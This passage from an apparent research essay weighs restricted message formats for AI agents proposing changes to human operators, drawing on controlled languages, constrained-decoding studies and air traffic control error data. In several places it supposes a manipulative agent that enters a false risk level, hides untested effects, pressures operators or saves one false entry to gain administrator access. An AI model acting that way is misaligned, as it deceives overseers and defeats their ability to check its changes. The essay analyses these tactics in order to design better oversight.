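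Players limited to 11 words scrolled past an average of 7.6 wrong interpretations per command, compared with 12.9 for players with free wording, but with so few players the difference could be due to chance. On scales from 0 to 100, the restricted players reported less effort (48.8 compared with 72.5) and rated their own performance higher (66.9 compared with 39.4), but they were no less frustrated. The most successful player with free wording used consistent phrases close to the restricted language and scrolled past only 4.1 interpretations per command. The least successful typed commands such as "move nothing" and scrolled past 28.9.

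Much of this benefit probably came from helping a simple program learn, and a current language model would not need that help. But the game had a fixed set of possible actions, like the shop's list of 12, and Mu and Sarkar expect restricted language to suit such tasks better than open-ended questions. That is a reason to treat the operator's APPROVE and ROLL BACK differently from a question like "what happens if we wait until Monday?"

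People used few words in these narrow tasks even when they were free to use more. Mu and Sarkar's unrestricted players used about 29 different words each. Zoltan-Ford's participants with free wording used about 30, not counting product names. A limit of a few dozen words may therefore hinder routine work only a little, if they are the right words for the job. Michaelis and colleagues' findings suggest that choosing those words is the hard part.

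### Language models that have to fill in a form

The experiments with people measured how well participants could express what they already knew. A format can also affect how well a language model solves the problem. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, software rules out each token that would break a set grammar, which guarantees a valid message. After "Risk:" in a PROPOSE message, for example, the model could continue only with LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH.

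In recent results, how much accuracy a required format costs depends heavily on the model. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that a required format made most open-weight models, which anyone can download, less accurate across most tasks and formats. Recent closed-weight models lost almost no accuracy. The loss in open-weight models occurred whether or not software enforced the format, so much of it seems to come from asking a model to reason and format at the same time.

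*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) measured larger losses in older and smaller models when they used JSON or XML, two common formats that put information into labelled fields. GPT-4o lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, the smaller GPT-4o-mini lost 28 in both formats, and Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, lost 30 to 36. A separate comparison on hard mathematics problems suggests that models lose accuracy when they have nowhere to write out their reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini only had to produce valid JSON, its accuracy fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance. When it had to submit its answer immediately as the contents of a form, its accuracy dropped to 10% and its typical output shrank from 752 tokens to 328.

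That last setting is close to an agent that may send only PROPOSE. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model forced into a rigid format may give a wrong answer in a valid form. Software that checks only the form would accept it. The shop's operator would see a proposal with a permitted action, a real component and an existing test number, and could not tell from its appearance that the agent had reasoned badly.

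This is a further drawback of restriction that *C* leaves out, because when a format makes the agent less accurate, operators also receive more bad changes. Suppose 5 in 100 proposals are bad and operators approve 40% of those, so two bad changes go live. If the format raises the number of bad proposals to 8, equally careful operators will approve 3.2.

### Reasoning first and filling in the form later

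The dispute over formats began in 2024, when researchers reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON form than when they reasoned freely. In 2025, others proved that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, without room to reason, can solve fewer kinds of problem. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it must answer immediately, it cannot solve a problem that needs more steps. Writing down intermediate results gives it more steps. A message set is a finite set of outputs, so the proof applies directly to an agent that cannot write anywhere else.

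*Constrained Decoding* (2026) defends software that forces a model's output to follow a grammar. If the prompt already asks for the format that the grammar enforces, the software excludes only answers that would have been invalid anyway. In the paper's experiments with matched prompts and formats, constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding. The paper also found that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than free reasoning. Both findings can hold because enforcement is harmless or useful once the model has worked out its answer, but the model should do its reasoning before it has to follow the format.

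*The Format Tax* found that open-weight models recover most of the lost accuracy if they first reason freely, either in a separate thinking stage before the answer or by writing an ordinary answer and converting it to the required format in a second pass. The shop's agent could likewise write out its full diagnosis of the failed payments before filling in PROPOSE. A cheap model that monitors the agent would also need to reason first, since smaller models tend to lose the most accuracy when they have to give a verdict at once.

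All these tests scored models on tasks they had no reason to get wrong, so they do not cover an agent that reasons well in private and then enters a false risk level. Free reasoning also produces a text, and the company has to decide who, if anyone, reads it. If the operator who approves changes reads it, the agent can once again argue for its proposal, and the channel no longer restricts much. If nobody reads it, the company misses the text where an honest agent would be most likely to mention the untested reporting service. The company could instead give the reasoning to a second person who may hold a proposal but not approve one. A misleading agent might talk that person out of objecting, but it would still need approval from an operator who had seen only the form.

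## How controlled languages are designed and tested on readers

Michaelis and colleagues concluded that a small vocabulary can work if it suits the task. Industries have chosen such vocabularies for decades by designing controlled languages. A leading example is Simplified Technical English (STE), which aircraft manufacturers use for maintenance manuals. Around 1980, European airlines had manuals from American, British, Dutch, French and Italian companies, and many of their mechanics had learned English as a second language. AECMA, the European aerospace industry's association, responded in 1985 with a guide called Simplified English. The current edition, from January 2025, contains 53 writing rules and about 900 approved words.

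### Building the language

Designers start by collecting the messages that people need. *A controlled language at Airbus* (Spaggiari, Beaujard and Cannesson, 2003) describes a controlled language for the warnings on cockpit screens, which Airbus began developing in 1998. The team reviewed about 40 existing controlled languages and collected about 3,000 sentences, which used only about 700 different words.

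The next step is to choose one word for each meaning and one meaning for each word. An expert at Airbus sorted the apparent synonyms into groups. If the words in a group differed in meaning, the team kept and defined them all. If they meant the same, the team recommended one and advised against the rest. Where the expert was unsure, the team asked eight pilots. The STE dictionary follows the same principle. Writers may "close" a door or a circuit breaker but not a meeting, and they must write "near" instead of "close to". They may use "test" only as a noun, so they write "do a test".

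Designers then set the sentence patterns. Airbus warnings had room for only 20 to 36 characters, so they usually left out words such as "of" and "in", and readers had to rely more on word order for the meaning. Spaggiari and colleagues give the example of a "young horse breaker", who may be young or may train young horses. They tested different word orders on 64 people, who had about 16 native languages among them and tended to connect adjacent words. The team wrote roughly 20 syntax rules.

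No general dictionary can list every part of an aircraft, so STE lets writers add technical nouns and verbs, such as "propeller" and "drill", if they fit the categories in its rules. The online shop's inventory of 400 components has the same function. Short codes also need testing. Airbus kept an abbreviation only if pilots could quickly expand it without context, and compared acronyms that differed by one letter to see how easily people might confuse them.

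Software can then check whether writers follow the rules. Boeing's checker flags missing articles, long strings of nouns, unapproved verb forms and sentences with several commands. Boeing acknowledges that no checker can verify every requirement, because some depend on human understanding. Designers also revise the language when users report problems. STE's maintenance group usually publishes a new edition every three years. The shop could revise its message set more often by reviewing every NO FIT message and every proposal that an operator misread.

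### One instruction, rewritten rule by rule

Suppose an engineer at the shop leaves this note: "Before restarting checkout service, new database connection timeout limit should be tested and old value recorded." The table applies STE's rules to it one at a time.

| Rule | Change to the note |
|---|---|
| Do not leave out articles | "the checkout service", "the new database connection timeout limit", "the old value" |
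| Use no more than three words in a noun | "the new timeout limit for database connections" |
| Avoid "-ing" forms of verbs | "Before you restart the checkout service" |
| Give instructions as direct commands | "test the new timeout limit" and "record the old value" |
| Use a word only as its approved part of speech | "do a test of the new timeout limit" |
| Write one instruction per sentence, and use lists for complex text | two numbered steps |

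The finished note reads:

> Before you restart the checkout service, do these steps:
> 1. Do a test of the new timeout limit for database connections.
> 2. Record the old timeout limit.

Readers can now tell who has to act and that both steps come before the restart, but the note has grown from 16 words to 25. STE makes instructions clearer partly by restoring the grammar that hurried writers leave out, while the shop's PROPOSE message has almost no grammar.

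### Phrases for ships and sentences for machines

Ships' crews need a spoken controlled language because officers from different countries must understand each other by radio. In 1973, a committee of the United Nations shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, agreed that crews with language difficulties should use English for navigation. The agency adopted a standard vocabulary in 1977 and replaced it in 2001 with the Standard Marine Communication Phrases, which also cover emergencies and work on board.

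Most of the phrases have fixed wording with gaps for details such as a position or a ship's name. Speakers can begin with one of eight markers, including INSTRUCTION, WARNING, INFORMATION and REQUEST, to show what kind of message follows. The phrases also avoid words that are easy to misunderstand. "You may enter the fairway" could be read as permission or as a prediction, so the approved version is "You have permission to enter the fairway."

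A computer can translate the strictest controlled languages into formal logic. One of these, Attempto Controlled English, developed at the University of Zurich, looks like ordinary English but gives every permitted sentence exactly one interpretation. In ordinary English, "The operator restarts a server with a script" could mean that the operator uses a script or that the server has one. In Attempto, "with a script" always describes the restarting, and a writer who means that the server has the script must write "a server that has a script". The computer will always interpret the sentence correctly, but a person who doesn't know the rule can still misread it.

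### Trials with readers

Holmback, Shubert and Spyridakis (1996), in *Issues in Conducting Empirical Evaluations of Controlled Languages*, describe an early trial of Simplified English that they ran with others. They gave each of 130 engineering students one of two Boeing maintenance procedures, in either the original wording or Simplified English, and then asked 20 questions. On the harder procedure, students who read Simplified English understood more and were better at finding where the manual gave the answer. Non-native speakers benefited most. On the easier procedure, the wording made no significant difference.

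In *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Improve Human Comprehension*, Jahchan (2019) reports that native speakers averaged 18.7 with Simplified English and 15.5 without it on the harder procedure, but 17.1 with it and 17.8 without it on the easier one. These figures may exaggerate the benefit for a whole manual, because the researchers wrote questions about the passages where the two versions differed. Some rewritten passages also contained more information, such as an added instruction to discard a part after removing it.

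A trial with working mechanics had similar results. For *Simplified English for Aircraft Workcards* (Chervak, Drury and Ouellette, 1996), 175 technicians from eight airlines answered questions about real workcards, the instruction sheets for maintenance jobs. Simplified English raised their accuracy from 76% to 86%. Among non-native speakers it rose from 67% to 87%, though there were only 18 of them. The improvement again came from the difficult texts.

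Jahchan reviews three later trials that found no significant benefit from Simplified English. In one, 18 people serviced a lawnmower engine. Another involved 148 maintenance students in Mexico City, and the third, Stewart's *Effect of AECMA Simplified English on the Comprehension of Aircraft Maintenance Procedures* (1998), tested 41 non-native speakers from 21 countries. The case for Simplified English is therefore strongest for difficult texts, while the evidence about non-native speakers conflicts. None of these trials found that it made people significantly faster. A short software proposal resembles the easy workcards more than the difficult ones, so simplifying its wording further might achieve little.

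These trials tested whole sets of rules, so it is hard to tell which rules helped. Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026) tested ten rules separately in *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*. They asked 55 nuclear engineers and 34 other people to judge statements about short instructions while remembering a three-digit number. Half of the instructions came from nuclear procedures, and the other half were cooking instructions with similar grammar.

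Avoiding negations, writing quantities as digits, and using the form "X or more" each made both groups more accurate. A limit of 25 words per sentence had no significant effect. Replacing implicit conditions with "if" and "otherwise" helped with the cooking instructions, but not when engineers read about nuclear plants. Martel and colleagues suggest that the engineers used their knowledge to resolve the ambiguity. Companies that test a message set only on experienced operators and familiar faults might therefore miss wording that would confuse those operators in an unusual situation. The results for individual rules are tentative, since each rule was tested on only two pairs of nuclear sentences and two pairs of cooking sentences.

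### When terse wording is harder to understand

Airbus's cockpit language was short enough for small screens, but pilots needed training to read it. For larger screens, Jahchan tested whether fuller sentences would be easier to understand. In the first of three experiments, 72 people read a message and decided whether a picture matched it. Some messages were terse, such as "Left container 20 kilos maximum available", and others were closer to ordinary English, such as "There are maximum 20 kilos available in the left container". The fuller wording reduced the median response time from 2.03 to 1.94 seconds without significantly changing the number of errors. In the second experiment, 30 people had more time to read. The overall difference disappeared, but fuller wording still helped them reject pictures that didn't match.

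In the third experiment, which was closer to operating a machine, 140 participants responded to messages on a touchscreen with mock aircraft controls. Thirty-seven of them had some flying experience.

| Time allowed | Correct with terse wording | Correct with fuller wording | Response time, terse | Response time, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 70% | 85% | 2.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
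| 12 seconds | 92% | 93% | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |

Fuller wording helped most when people were in a hurry. One reason may be that a terse message such as "Engine 1.....On" can mean that the engine is on or that the pilot should turn it on. Participants understood the terse format better as a statement than as a command, although Airbus used it for commands. People who knew the Airbus language well tended to prefer the terse messages, but they too performed better with the fuller ones.

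Spoken warnings show a similar pattern. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) cites a 1976 study by Simpson in which pilots heard synthesised speech. The pilots responded about a second sooner to "The fuel pressure is low" than to "Fuel low", even counting the extra time the sentence took to play.

A terse operator channel might therefore cause the most mistakes when an operator has to decide quickly, which is also when a manipulative agent would have the most to gain. But a restricted channel doesn't have to be terse. The shop's software could turn the fields of PROPOSE into a standard sentence, such as "The agent asks for permission to raise the checkout database timeout." This would give the agent no more freedom, because it would still choose only the contents of the fields.

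### Natural language as a way to command machines

The trials above concern people reading instructions. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army, is about commanding machines, and argues that natural language is unsuitable for this when the stakes are high. He starts with animals, which signal honestly when their interests coincide, as when bees tell their sisters where to find pollen, but often deceive each other when they compete. Human language evolved among people who both cooperated and competed, so he expects it will always be somewhat ambiguous and depend on context. Programming languages avoid both problems because programmers spell out everything the computer needs.

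Freestone's example of an ambiguous command is a request for a flight next Wednesday "some time around 7", which leaves unclear which Wednesday is meant and how close to seven the flight must be. He also warns about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads. This works because language models receive instructions and data in the same form. Restricting the operator to fixed commands would not prevent it if the agent still reads web pages and other people's messages.

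Freestone accepts that his remedies would make AI systems less useful. Rigid prompt formats are more precise, but they remove the flexibility and ease of use that make language models attractive. He also recommends back briefing, in which the agent explains what it has understood before it acts, but this takes time and may lead the system to refuse some legitimate requests. He would limit agents to low-stakes office work, forbid them to operate users' computers or communicate with each other, and require human approval for any action outside the system. His view that agents are nowhere near reliable enough to use a person's computer is out of date, since they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ambiguity seems to be a smaller obstacle than he expected, but hidden commands remain a danger.

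The best reply to Freestone is that a fixed language can express only the intentions its designers foresaw. For example, none of the ten messages lets an operator at the shop say, "Keep payments running tonight, even if the reports are late." The operator could approve or hold each proposal with that priority in mind, but the agent would not know why and could not apply the same priority to a new problem. Armies face the same difficulty, so they try to convey the purpose of an order as well as the order itself.

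Critics have long complained that restricted vocabularies limit what people can express. Jahchan and colleagues quote Rudolf Flesch, who wrote in 1944 that Basic English, with its 850 words, would reduce Churchill to calling Hitler "a very bad man". Freestone partly concedes the problem by often preferring back briefing, in which the operator speaks freely and the agent restates the instruction in its own words, to rigid prompts. The agent's restatement could, however, change the meaning. Requiring the agent to use fixed commands for the restatement would limit that risk, but only for instructions that the commands can express.

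### Which design rules would hinder a manipulator

Designers created these languages to prevent misunderstandings between people who want to understand each other. The author of a manual and the mechanic who reads it both want the aircraft to be safe. Without a shared goal, a small vocabulary does not make communication honest. Freestone describes how a threatened cat arches its back and raises its fur to look bigger, which is deception with very few signals. Much of the pressure in the shop's original free-text proposal would also survive STE's sentence rules:

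> The failures stop 40 orders each hour. The team in Dublin approved the change. Approve the change in the next 10 minutes.

In *From Tradition to Innovation*, Wang and Friginal (2025) compared two generations of maintenance manuals for the same type of aircraft, 8.2 million words in all. The grammar changed in several ways, but scores on a standard measure of openly persuasive language did not change significantly. This is weak evidence about STE, because most of the older text was also written after STE was introduced, and maintenance manuals rarely try to persuade anyone.

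None of the reading trials involved a writer who wanted to mislead, so the effects on a manipulator in this table are inferred.

| Design rule | What it does for honest users | Effect on a manipulative agent |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning per word | Prevents two people from understanding a word differently | Hinders misleading wordplay, but not a plain lie |
| Short sentences with one instruction each | Makes steps harder to miss | Makes claims easier to check, but doesn't limit their number |
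| Active voice | Shows who has to act | Makes the agent name who tested or approved something, which the operator can check |
| No negations | Prevents readers from overlooking "not" | Could help the agent if the rule discourages "not tested" |
| Markers such as REQUEST and INFORMATION | Separate orders from reports | Make it harder to disguise a request as a neutral report |
| Technical names | Identify the right component | No effect if the list is fixed, but an agent that can name files or tests could hide an argument in a name |
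| Automatic checker | Catches accidental rule-breaking | Enforces the other rules, but can't tell whether a well-formed message is true |
| Revision from error reports | Removes wording that confuses people | Little effect, because people who have been deceived may not know it |
| No evaluative adjectives | Replaces vague words such as "minor" with facts | Blocks flattery and loaded descriptions, but not a selective choice of facts |
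| Mandatory fields | Remind the writer to include important facts | Force the agent to disclose a fact, lie about it or leave a visible gap |
| No appeals to urgency, authority or sympathy | Keeps messages short, but may exclude a real deadline | Blocks open pressure, but not a false fact that creates the same pressure |

Mandatory fields look especially promising because they could reduce both deception and honest omissions. If the NOT TESTED message were optional, an agent could hide an untested effect by not sending it. If PROPOSE had a required field for untested effects, the agent would have to make a false entry to hide one. The field would help only with omissions the designer had thought to ask about.

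A more obvious drawback of banning appeals is that the ban could also exclude a real reason to hurry, such as the 40 lost orders an hour. The shop's own monitoring software could solve this by displaying current losses beside every proposal. The operator would then know how urgent the problem was without relying on the agent, and the agent could not mention the losses only when they supported its case.

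## Air traffic control recordings and data-link messages

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by radio in standard phraseology, and their facilities keep recordings. These recordings provide hours of evidence from live commands, whereas reading trials test whether people understand a fixed language on paper. Aviation has also begun to replace some radio calls with typed messages from a preset list, the closest working example of a message set between an operator and a remote system.

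### How a clearance works

A clearance is a controller's permission or instruction to do something, such as climb, turn or change radio frequency. The controller says the aircraft's call sign, so that everyone on the shared frequency knows who has to act, and then a fixed phrase containing a value, such as "climb and maintain four thousand". The pilot reads the instruction back with the call sign. The controller then checks the readback against the original instruction, a step called the hearback, and can correct any mistake.

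Radio phraseology, like Simplified Technical English, allows each word only one meaning. Wynne explains in *The Psychological Reality of ESP Processing* that speakers must say "climb", for example, because "ascend" sounds too much like "descend". Speakers also leave out the articles that manuals keep, because a controller has to leave room on the frequency for other aircraft, while a mechanic has time to read a longer sentence.

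The words that remain help identify what numbers refer to. Without a word such as "heading" or "knots", the digits 3-5-0 could be a heading, an altitude or a speed. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix call these words anchors in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (2006).

A later study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), includes an exchange in which a pilot read back the wrong altitude. The controller told the pilot to "resume normal speed" and "climb maintain flight level two three zero", which is about 23,000 feet. The pilot answered, "Okay, normal speed, and up to flight level two four zero," and gave the call sign. "Okay" and "up to" are harmless departures from the standard phrases, but the single wrong digit is dangerous. It would take the aircraft 1,000 feet too high,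 and the controller has to catch it in a reply that otherwise sounds normal.

### Error rates in recorded traffic

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) reports on 47 hours of tape from eight US centres that handle en route traffic, between departure and approach. A former controller and three pilots reviewed the tapes and found 27 communication errors in 3,576 clearances, or 0.8%. Pilots also asked controllers to repeat all or part of 51 clearances. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control Center* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) reports nearly the same error rate more than two decades later, with nine readback errors in 1,169 clearances and instructions.

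Prinzo and co-authors, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported much higher figures. Their 2006 study covered five of the busiest US approach facilities, which guide aircraft towards and away from airports, and their 2009 study covered five en route centres.

| Recordings | Hours | Sample | Readbacks with errors | Errors the controller left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
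| En route, Cardosi | 47 | 3,576 clearances | 0.8% | 11% |
| Approach and departure, Prinzo and colleagues (2006) | 52 | 11,159 messages | 6.2% | 92% |
| En route, Prinzo and colleagues (2009) | 51 | 3,799 readbacks | 4.0% wrong, another 67.4% incomplete | not reported |
| En route, Lennertz and colleagues | 10 | 1,169 clearances and instructions | 0.8% | 22% |

Much of the difference comes from scoring. Cardosi counted a readback as wrong only if the pilot said something different from the instruction, while Prinzo and co-authors compared each readback with the wording in the FAA's handbook for controllers. When they applied a more lenient standard to the 2006 recordings, the error rate fell from 6.2% to 1.3%.

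Omissions made up 64% of the errors in 2006. Pilots left out a digit, for example, or the place where a speed limit ended. Another 34% were substitutions, such as a wrong number, and 3% were transpositions, in which pilots swapped digits or places. The 2009 study scored omissions more strictly. Two-thirds of its readbacks were incomplete but otherwise correct, and nearly all of these lacked only an anchor, such as "point" in a radio frequency. Prinzo and colleagues (2009) cite earlier evidence that dropping such words does not affect what pilots do.

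The 4.0% of readbacks with a substitution or transposition are more worrying, although even this figure includes some slang. For example, a few pilots read back the frequency 119.0 as "nineteen zip". The controller probably understood, but a foreign pilot listening on the same frequency might not have.

Controllers corrected only 8% of the errors in the 2006 recordings. They corrected 30% of wrong numbers (38 of 128) but less than 2% of omissions. According to Prinzo and colleagues (2006), researchers who sit beside controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after a flawed readback. Controllers can let some errors pass because they also watch the aircraft on a display and can step in if one goes the wrong way. A listener therefore cannot tell from a recording whether the controller missed an error or chose to ignore it. At the online shop, an operator who relied only on the agent's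 CONFIRM message would lack this backup, so the company would need software that independently checks what the agent does.

### When a message contains too much

Pilots are more likely to make readback errors when clearances are longer. Cardosi counted the pieces of information in each clearance, such as a new altitude or the direction of a turn. The readback error rate was 0.4% for clearances with one piece, 0.7% with three and 1.4% with four. Clearances with five or more pieces were about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. If requests for repeats are counted as failures along with readback errors, 8% of these long clearances failed, compared with 1 to 3% of shorter ones.

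Prinzo and co-authors counted topics, such as altitude, heading or speed. The last column of this table shows the number of faulty readbacks in the 2006 study divided by the number of topics pilots had to read back.

| Topics in the message | Share of messages | Readbacks with an error | Faulty readbacks per 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 29% | 6.1% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 11% | 8.5% | 2.8 |
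| 4 | 5% | 25.7% | 6.4 |

These figures suggest that splitting a message with two or three topics would not prevent errors, because pilots would have more readbacks to get wrong. Splitting messages with four topics might help, because they produced 148 faulty readbacks and the same instructions would have produced about 88 at the single-topic rate. In Cardosi's data, the error rate per piece of information similarly stays at 0.4% or less for clearances with up to four pieces and then roughly doubles, although the figure for long clearances is based on only seven errors. The 2009 study's advice to put no more than three topics in a transmission therefore seems sensible, but cutting every message to a single instruction would probably achieve little.

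The likely reason is that spoken words start to fade from memory after about two seconds unless the listener rehearses them, and pilots often have other work to do. In the 2006 recordings, length affected readbacks only among pilots on approach, when they are busiest. An experiment by Bürki-Cohen, summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation (1998), also found that a clearance's complexity and format affect how well pilots remember it.

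A message's familiarity may matter as much as its length. Prinzo and colleagues (2006) describe a 2002 experiment in which airline pilots wrote down 28 recorded clearances. The pilots got both elements of one two-element clearance wrong but correctly copied 92% of an eight-element clearance. The experimenters suggested that pilots copy more accurately when they know the procedures and place names. The number of words or fields is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a message is.

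Adding detail to one topic also seems to affect pilots' errors differently from adding topics. The instruction "contact Minneapolis Center 118.8" has one topic, but the 2009 study gave it a complexity score of six because the pilot has to remember the centre and each digit. More detail led pilots to leave out more words but did not significantly increase the number of wrong values, whereas more topics increased both.

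For the shop, this favours limiting each PROPOSE message to one change, even if the message has several fields. The rule would also stop an agent from pairing a doubtful change with a good one. It may reduce honest mistakes less than in aviation, because a written proposal stays on the screen and the operator does not have to memorise it.

Sending more messages leaves less free time on a shared channel. At Kansas City, the frequency was in use 35% of the time on average, but 64% in the busiest hour. Lennertz and colleagues note that the busiest periods came with heavy traffic, bad weather and turbulence, when pilots are most likely to need a different route or altitude. A strict limit on turns in an operator channel could also leave too little room to communicate, since an agent and its operator will have most to discuss when something has gone wrong.

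### Departures from the standard phrases

The recordings contain plenty of non-standard wording, and stricter enforcement of the vocabulary would be the obvious remedy if that wording caused most errors. Some pilots in the 2006 study used "point", as in radio frequencies, to say "three point five" for an altitude of 3,500 feet or "two point seven on the speed" for 270 knots.

Yet non-standard wording accompanied only 3 of the 27 errors that Cardosi examined (11%) and 91 of the 688 faulty readbacks in 2006 (13%). Neither study counted how often pilots used such wording without making an error, so they cannot show whether it raises the risk. In one of Cardosi's examples, a pilot began a reply with "Hey, understand" and then got the heading wrong. Cardosi concluded that the opening had not contributed to the error. The controller had given several instructions at once and corrected the heading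 mid-sentence, which may have made the message harder to follow.

A study of Malaysian air traffic seems to point the other way. In *Miscommunication in Pilot-controller Interaction*, Hamzah and Wong (2018) found 126 miscommunications in 30 hours of recordings and attributed 53% of them to departures from procedure. Vague, incomplete or overly complex instructions and requests accounted for 27%, unclear speech for 10%, mishearing for 6% and poor English for 4%. The last figure is surprisingly low, since all the controllers were non-native speakers of English.

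The 53% is hard to interpret, however, because the definitions overlap. Hamzah and Wong counted an absent or incomplete readback as both a sign of miscommunication and a departure from procedure. In one of their examples, a pilot read back a heading but left out the word "left". The pilot may have understood the instruction, and the US studies would have recorded an omission. The 53% therefore reflects both how often people broke the rules and how often rule-breaking caused confusion.

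In *Aviation English Research Project*, a 2017 study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, Clark analysed 267 incident reports from 2012 and 2013 that involved miscommunication. Non-standard phraseology featured in 6% of them, problems with numbers in 16%, confused call signs in 15% and errors that the controller did not catch in 23%. A report could fall into several categories, and many had too little detail for Clark to tell whether language had played a part. Clark also found that native English speakers contribute to miscommunication by relying too much on plain language, which has more words and slang for a foreign listener to decode.

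Overloaded messages probably explain no more of the errors than non-standard wording does. In the 2006 study, the excess errors in messages with four topics account for about 60 of the 688 faulty readbacks (9%). A third of the faulty readbacks followed messages with a single topic, and about half of the errors Cardosi found occurred in clearances with one or two pieces of information. Many errors therefore seem to be ordinary slips in short, correctly worded exchanges.

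The errors often involve numbers. Radio frequencies accounted for 41% of Cardosi's errors and for eight of the nine at Kansas City. Standard phrases identify a number as a frequency, but a wrong frequency fits the phrase as well as the right one. The shop's PROPOSE message has the same weakness, because TEST 8814 is as valid an entry as TEST 8841. Displaying the record's title and date beside the number would help the operator notice when the agent has cited the wrong test.

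### Clearances by data link

Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) replace some radio calls with text. The controller picks most messages from a preset list and fills in values such as an altitude. The pilot usually replies with a standard response, such as WILCO ("will comply") or UNABLE. Free text is possible, but aviation guidance discourages it. For situations the list does not cover, controllers and pilots can still use plain language over voice radio.

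The shop's message set has the same main parts as data-link messages: typed fields, standard replies and a fallback. Controllers usually instruct pilots, while the shop's agent proposes changes to its operator. A pilot's request for a new altitude, which the controller can grant or refuse, is closer to PROPOSE.

Prinzo and colleagues (2009) suggested building message sets so that complex clearances could be sent by data link. They also proposed displaying a new route on the cockpit map, where the pilot could accept, reject or negotiate it. The FAA planned to introduce data link at Kansas City from 2019, and Lennertz and colleagues recorded the voice traffic there beforehand as a baseline. Altitude clearances and the calls that hand an aircraft over to the next controller made up 46% of controllers' transmissions, and the first version of the system could carry both with a short list of messages.

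Data link avoids several problems with speech. Accents and fast talking do not matter, and two people cannot block each other by transmitting at once. Such blocking affected almost 2% of transmissions at Kansas City. The system delivers a message only to the aircraft the controller selected, so another pilot cannot accept it by mistake, as happened four times in the 2006 recordings. Pilots can reread the text, and some aircraft can load the values directly into their systems. Values in free text cannot be loaded this way, because the software can only use values whose meaning is defined.

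Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller using data link can still send the wrong clearance, and a pilot can still misread the right one. They describe data link as immune to readback and hearback errors, but this is partly because it removes the spoken readback. A pilot who mishears an altitude over the radio will usually repeat the wrong number, which gives the controller a chance to notice, whereas a pilot who misreads one on data link can send the same WILCO as a pilot who understood it.

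Conditional clearances are especially prone to this problem. Suppose a controller instructs a pilot to start climbing at 15:30. A pilot who overlooks the time may reply WILCO and climb at once, and the controller will learn of the mistake only when the aircraft's altitude changes. Clearer wording, such as first telling the pilot to maintain the present altitude, could make the condition harder to miss. The shop could go further with a condition such as "after tonight's backup". If the operator entered it in a separate field, the software could block the change until the backup had finished, even if the agent misinterpreted the condition.

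The shop's CONFIRM message restores the readback, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than a pilot's readback, because a program can copy an instruction into the message without the agent having interpreted it correctly. For unusual instructions, a better test would be to have the agent list the exact components it is about to change.

Private messages also deprive everyone else of information. Clark found 18 incident reports that involved several languages on one frequency, which can leave pilots unaware of what nearby aircraft are doing. Data link could have a similar effect, because other crews cannot overhear the clearances. A company that replaced a shared chat room with private approval messages would likewise lose the chance for a colleague to read a message and object.

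Fewer exchanges can also make it harder to notice a lost connection. When an aircraft moves to a new controller, the pilot normally calls in by radio. With data link, a controller can instead tell the pilot to monitor the new frequency without calling. Lennertz and colleagues report fears that this will lead to more lost contact, but also that New Zealand, Australia and Canada have successfully used these silent transfers in parts of their airspace for many years. The study measured only voice traffic, so the benefits it lists are forecasts, and it provides no data-link error rate to compare with the 0.8% for speech.

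### What the recordings leave out

The recordings provide good estimates of how often trained people make certain mistakes in routine work. They are less useful for estimating how many mistakes the fixed language prevents, because there is no comparable set of flights on which everyone spoke freely. They therefore cannot provide a value for *C*, the harm that a restriction does when the agent is honest.

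The recordings also miss some routine misunderstandings. If a pilot answers only "roger", a listener can't tell whether the pilot understood the instruction. In Cardosi's sample, pilots acknowledged 6% of clearances without reading them back. Cardosi notes that the consequences of a misunderstanding may appear after the aircraft has moved to another controller. The analysts could miss these consequences because they listened to each sector for an hour at a time and did not follow individual flights.

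Rare events are even harder to study this way. If an event never occurs in *n* independent clearances, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For Cardosi's 3,576 clearances, that limit is about one in 1,200. The FAA counted 120.5 million aircraft operations in 2003, so an event too rare to appear on 47 hours of tape could still happen often across the country. For example, Cardosi found no errors caused by blocked transmissions, but warned that a microphone stuck in the transmit position could be very serious in busy airspace. The Malaysian recordings may be even less informative about emergencies, because Hamzah and Wong had to select conversations without sensitive content.

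Wynne collected radio calls from emergencies and other unusual situations over fifteen years. The collection cannot provide error rates, but it shows speakers hesitating, restarting sentences and turning orders into polite suggestions when no fixed phrase fits. At Chicago's O'Hare airport in 2010, a controller saw smoke coming from an airliner's brakes and told the pilot, a non-native speaker of English, "you might want to pull into the pad". The pilot responded only after the controller switched to "just stop". A plain-language fallback may therefore need its own rule, such as requiring people to state the action they want before they explain it.

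Deception is missing from the recordings for a different reason. Pilots and controllers share a goal, as the writers and readers of manuals do. The researchers also checked whether a readback matched the instruction, not whether anyone was telling the truth, so they would have counted a perfect readback as a success even if the pilot then ignored the clearance.

A low error rate is therefore not evidence about *M*, the deception that a restriction prevents. A manipulative agent can choose which messages to falsify, whereas honest mistakes occur in important and trivial messages alike. An agent that entered one false risk level in 1,000 proposals would have an error rate of 0.1%, well below that of airline pilots, and it could save the false entry for the one change that gave it administrator access.

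## Approval prompts and alerts in daily use

The approve-or-deny prompt is the narrowest operator channel in wide use. An AI agent stops before an action, the software displays the action, and the operator answers yes or no. The prompt depends on the operator's attention, because catching one false risk level in 1,000 proposals requires reading all 1,000.

### What a prompt shows

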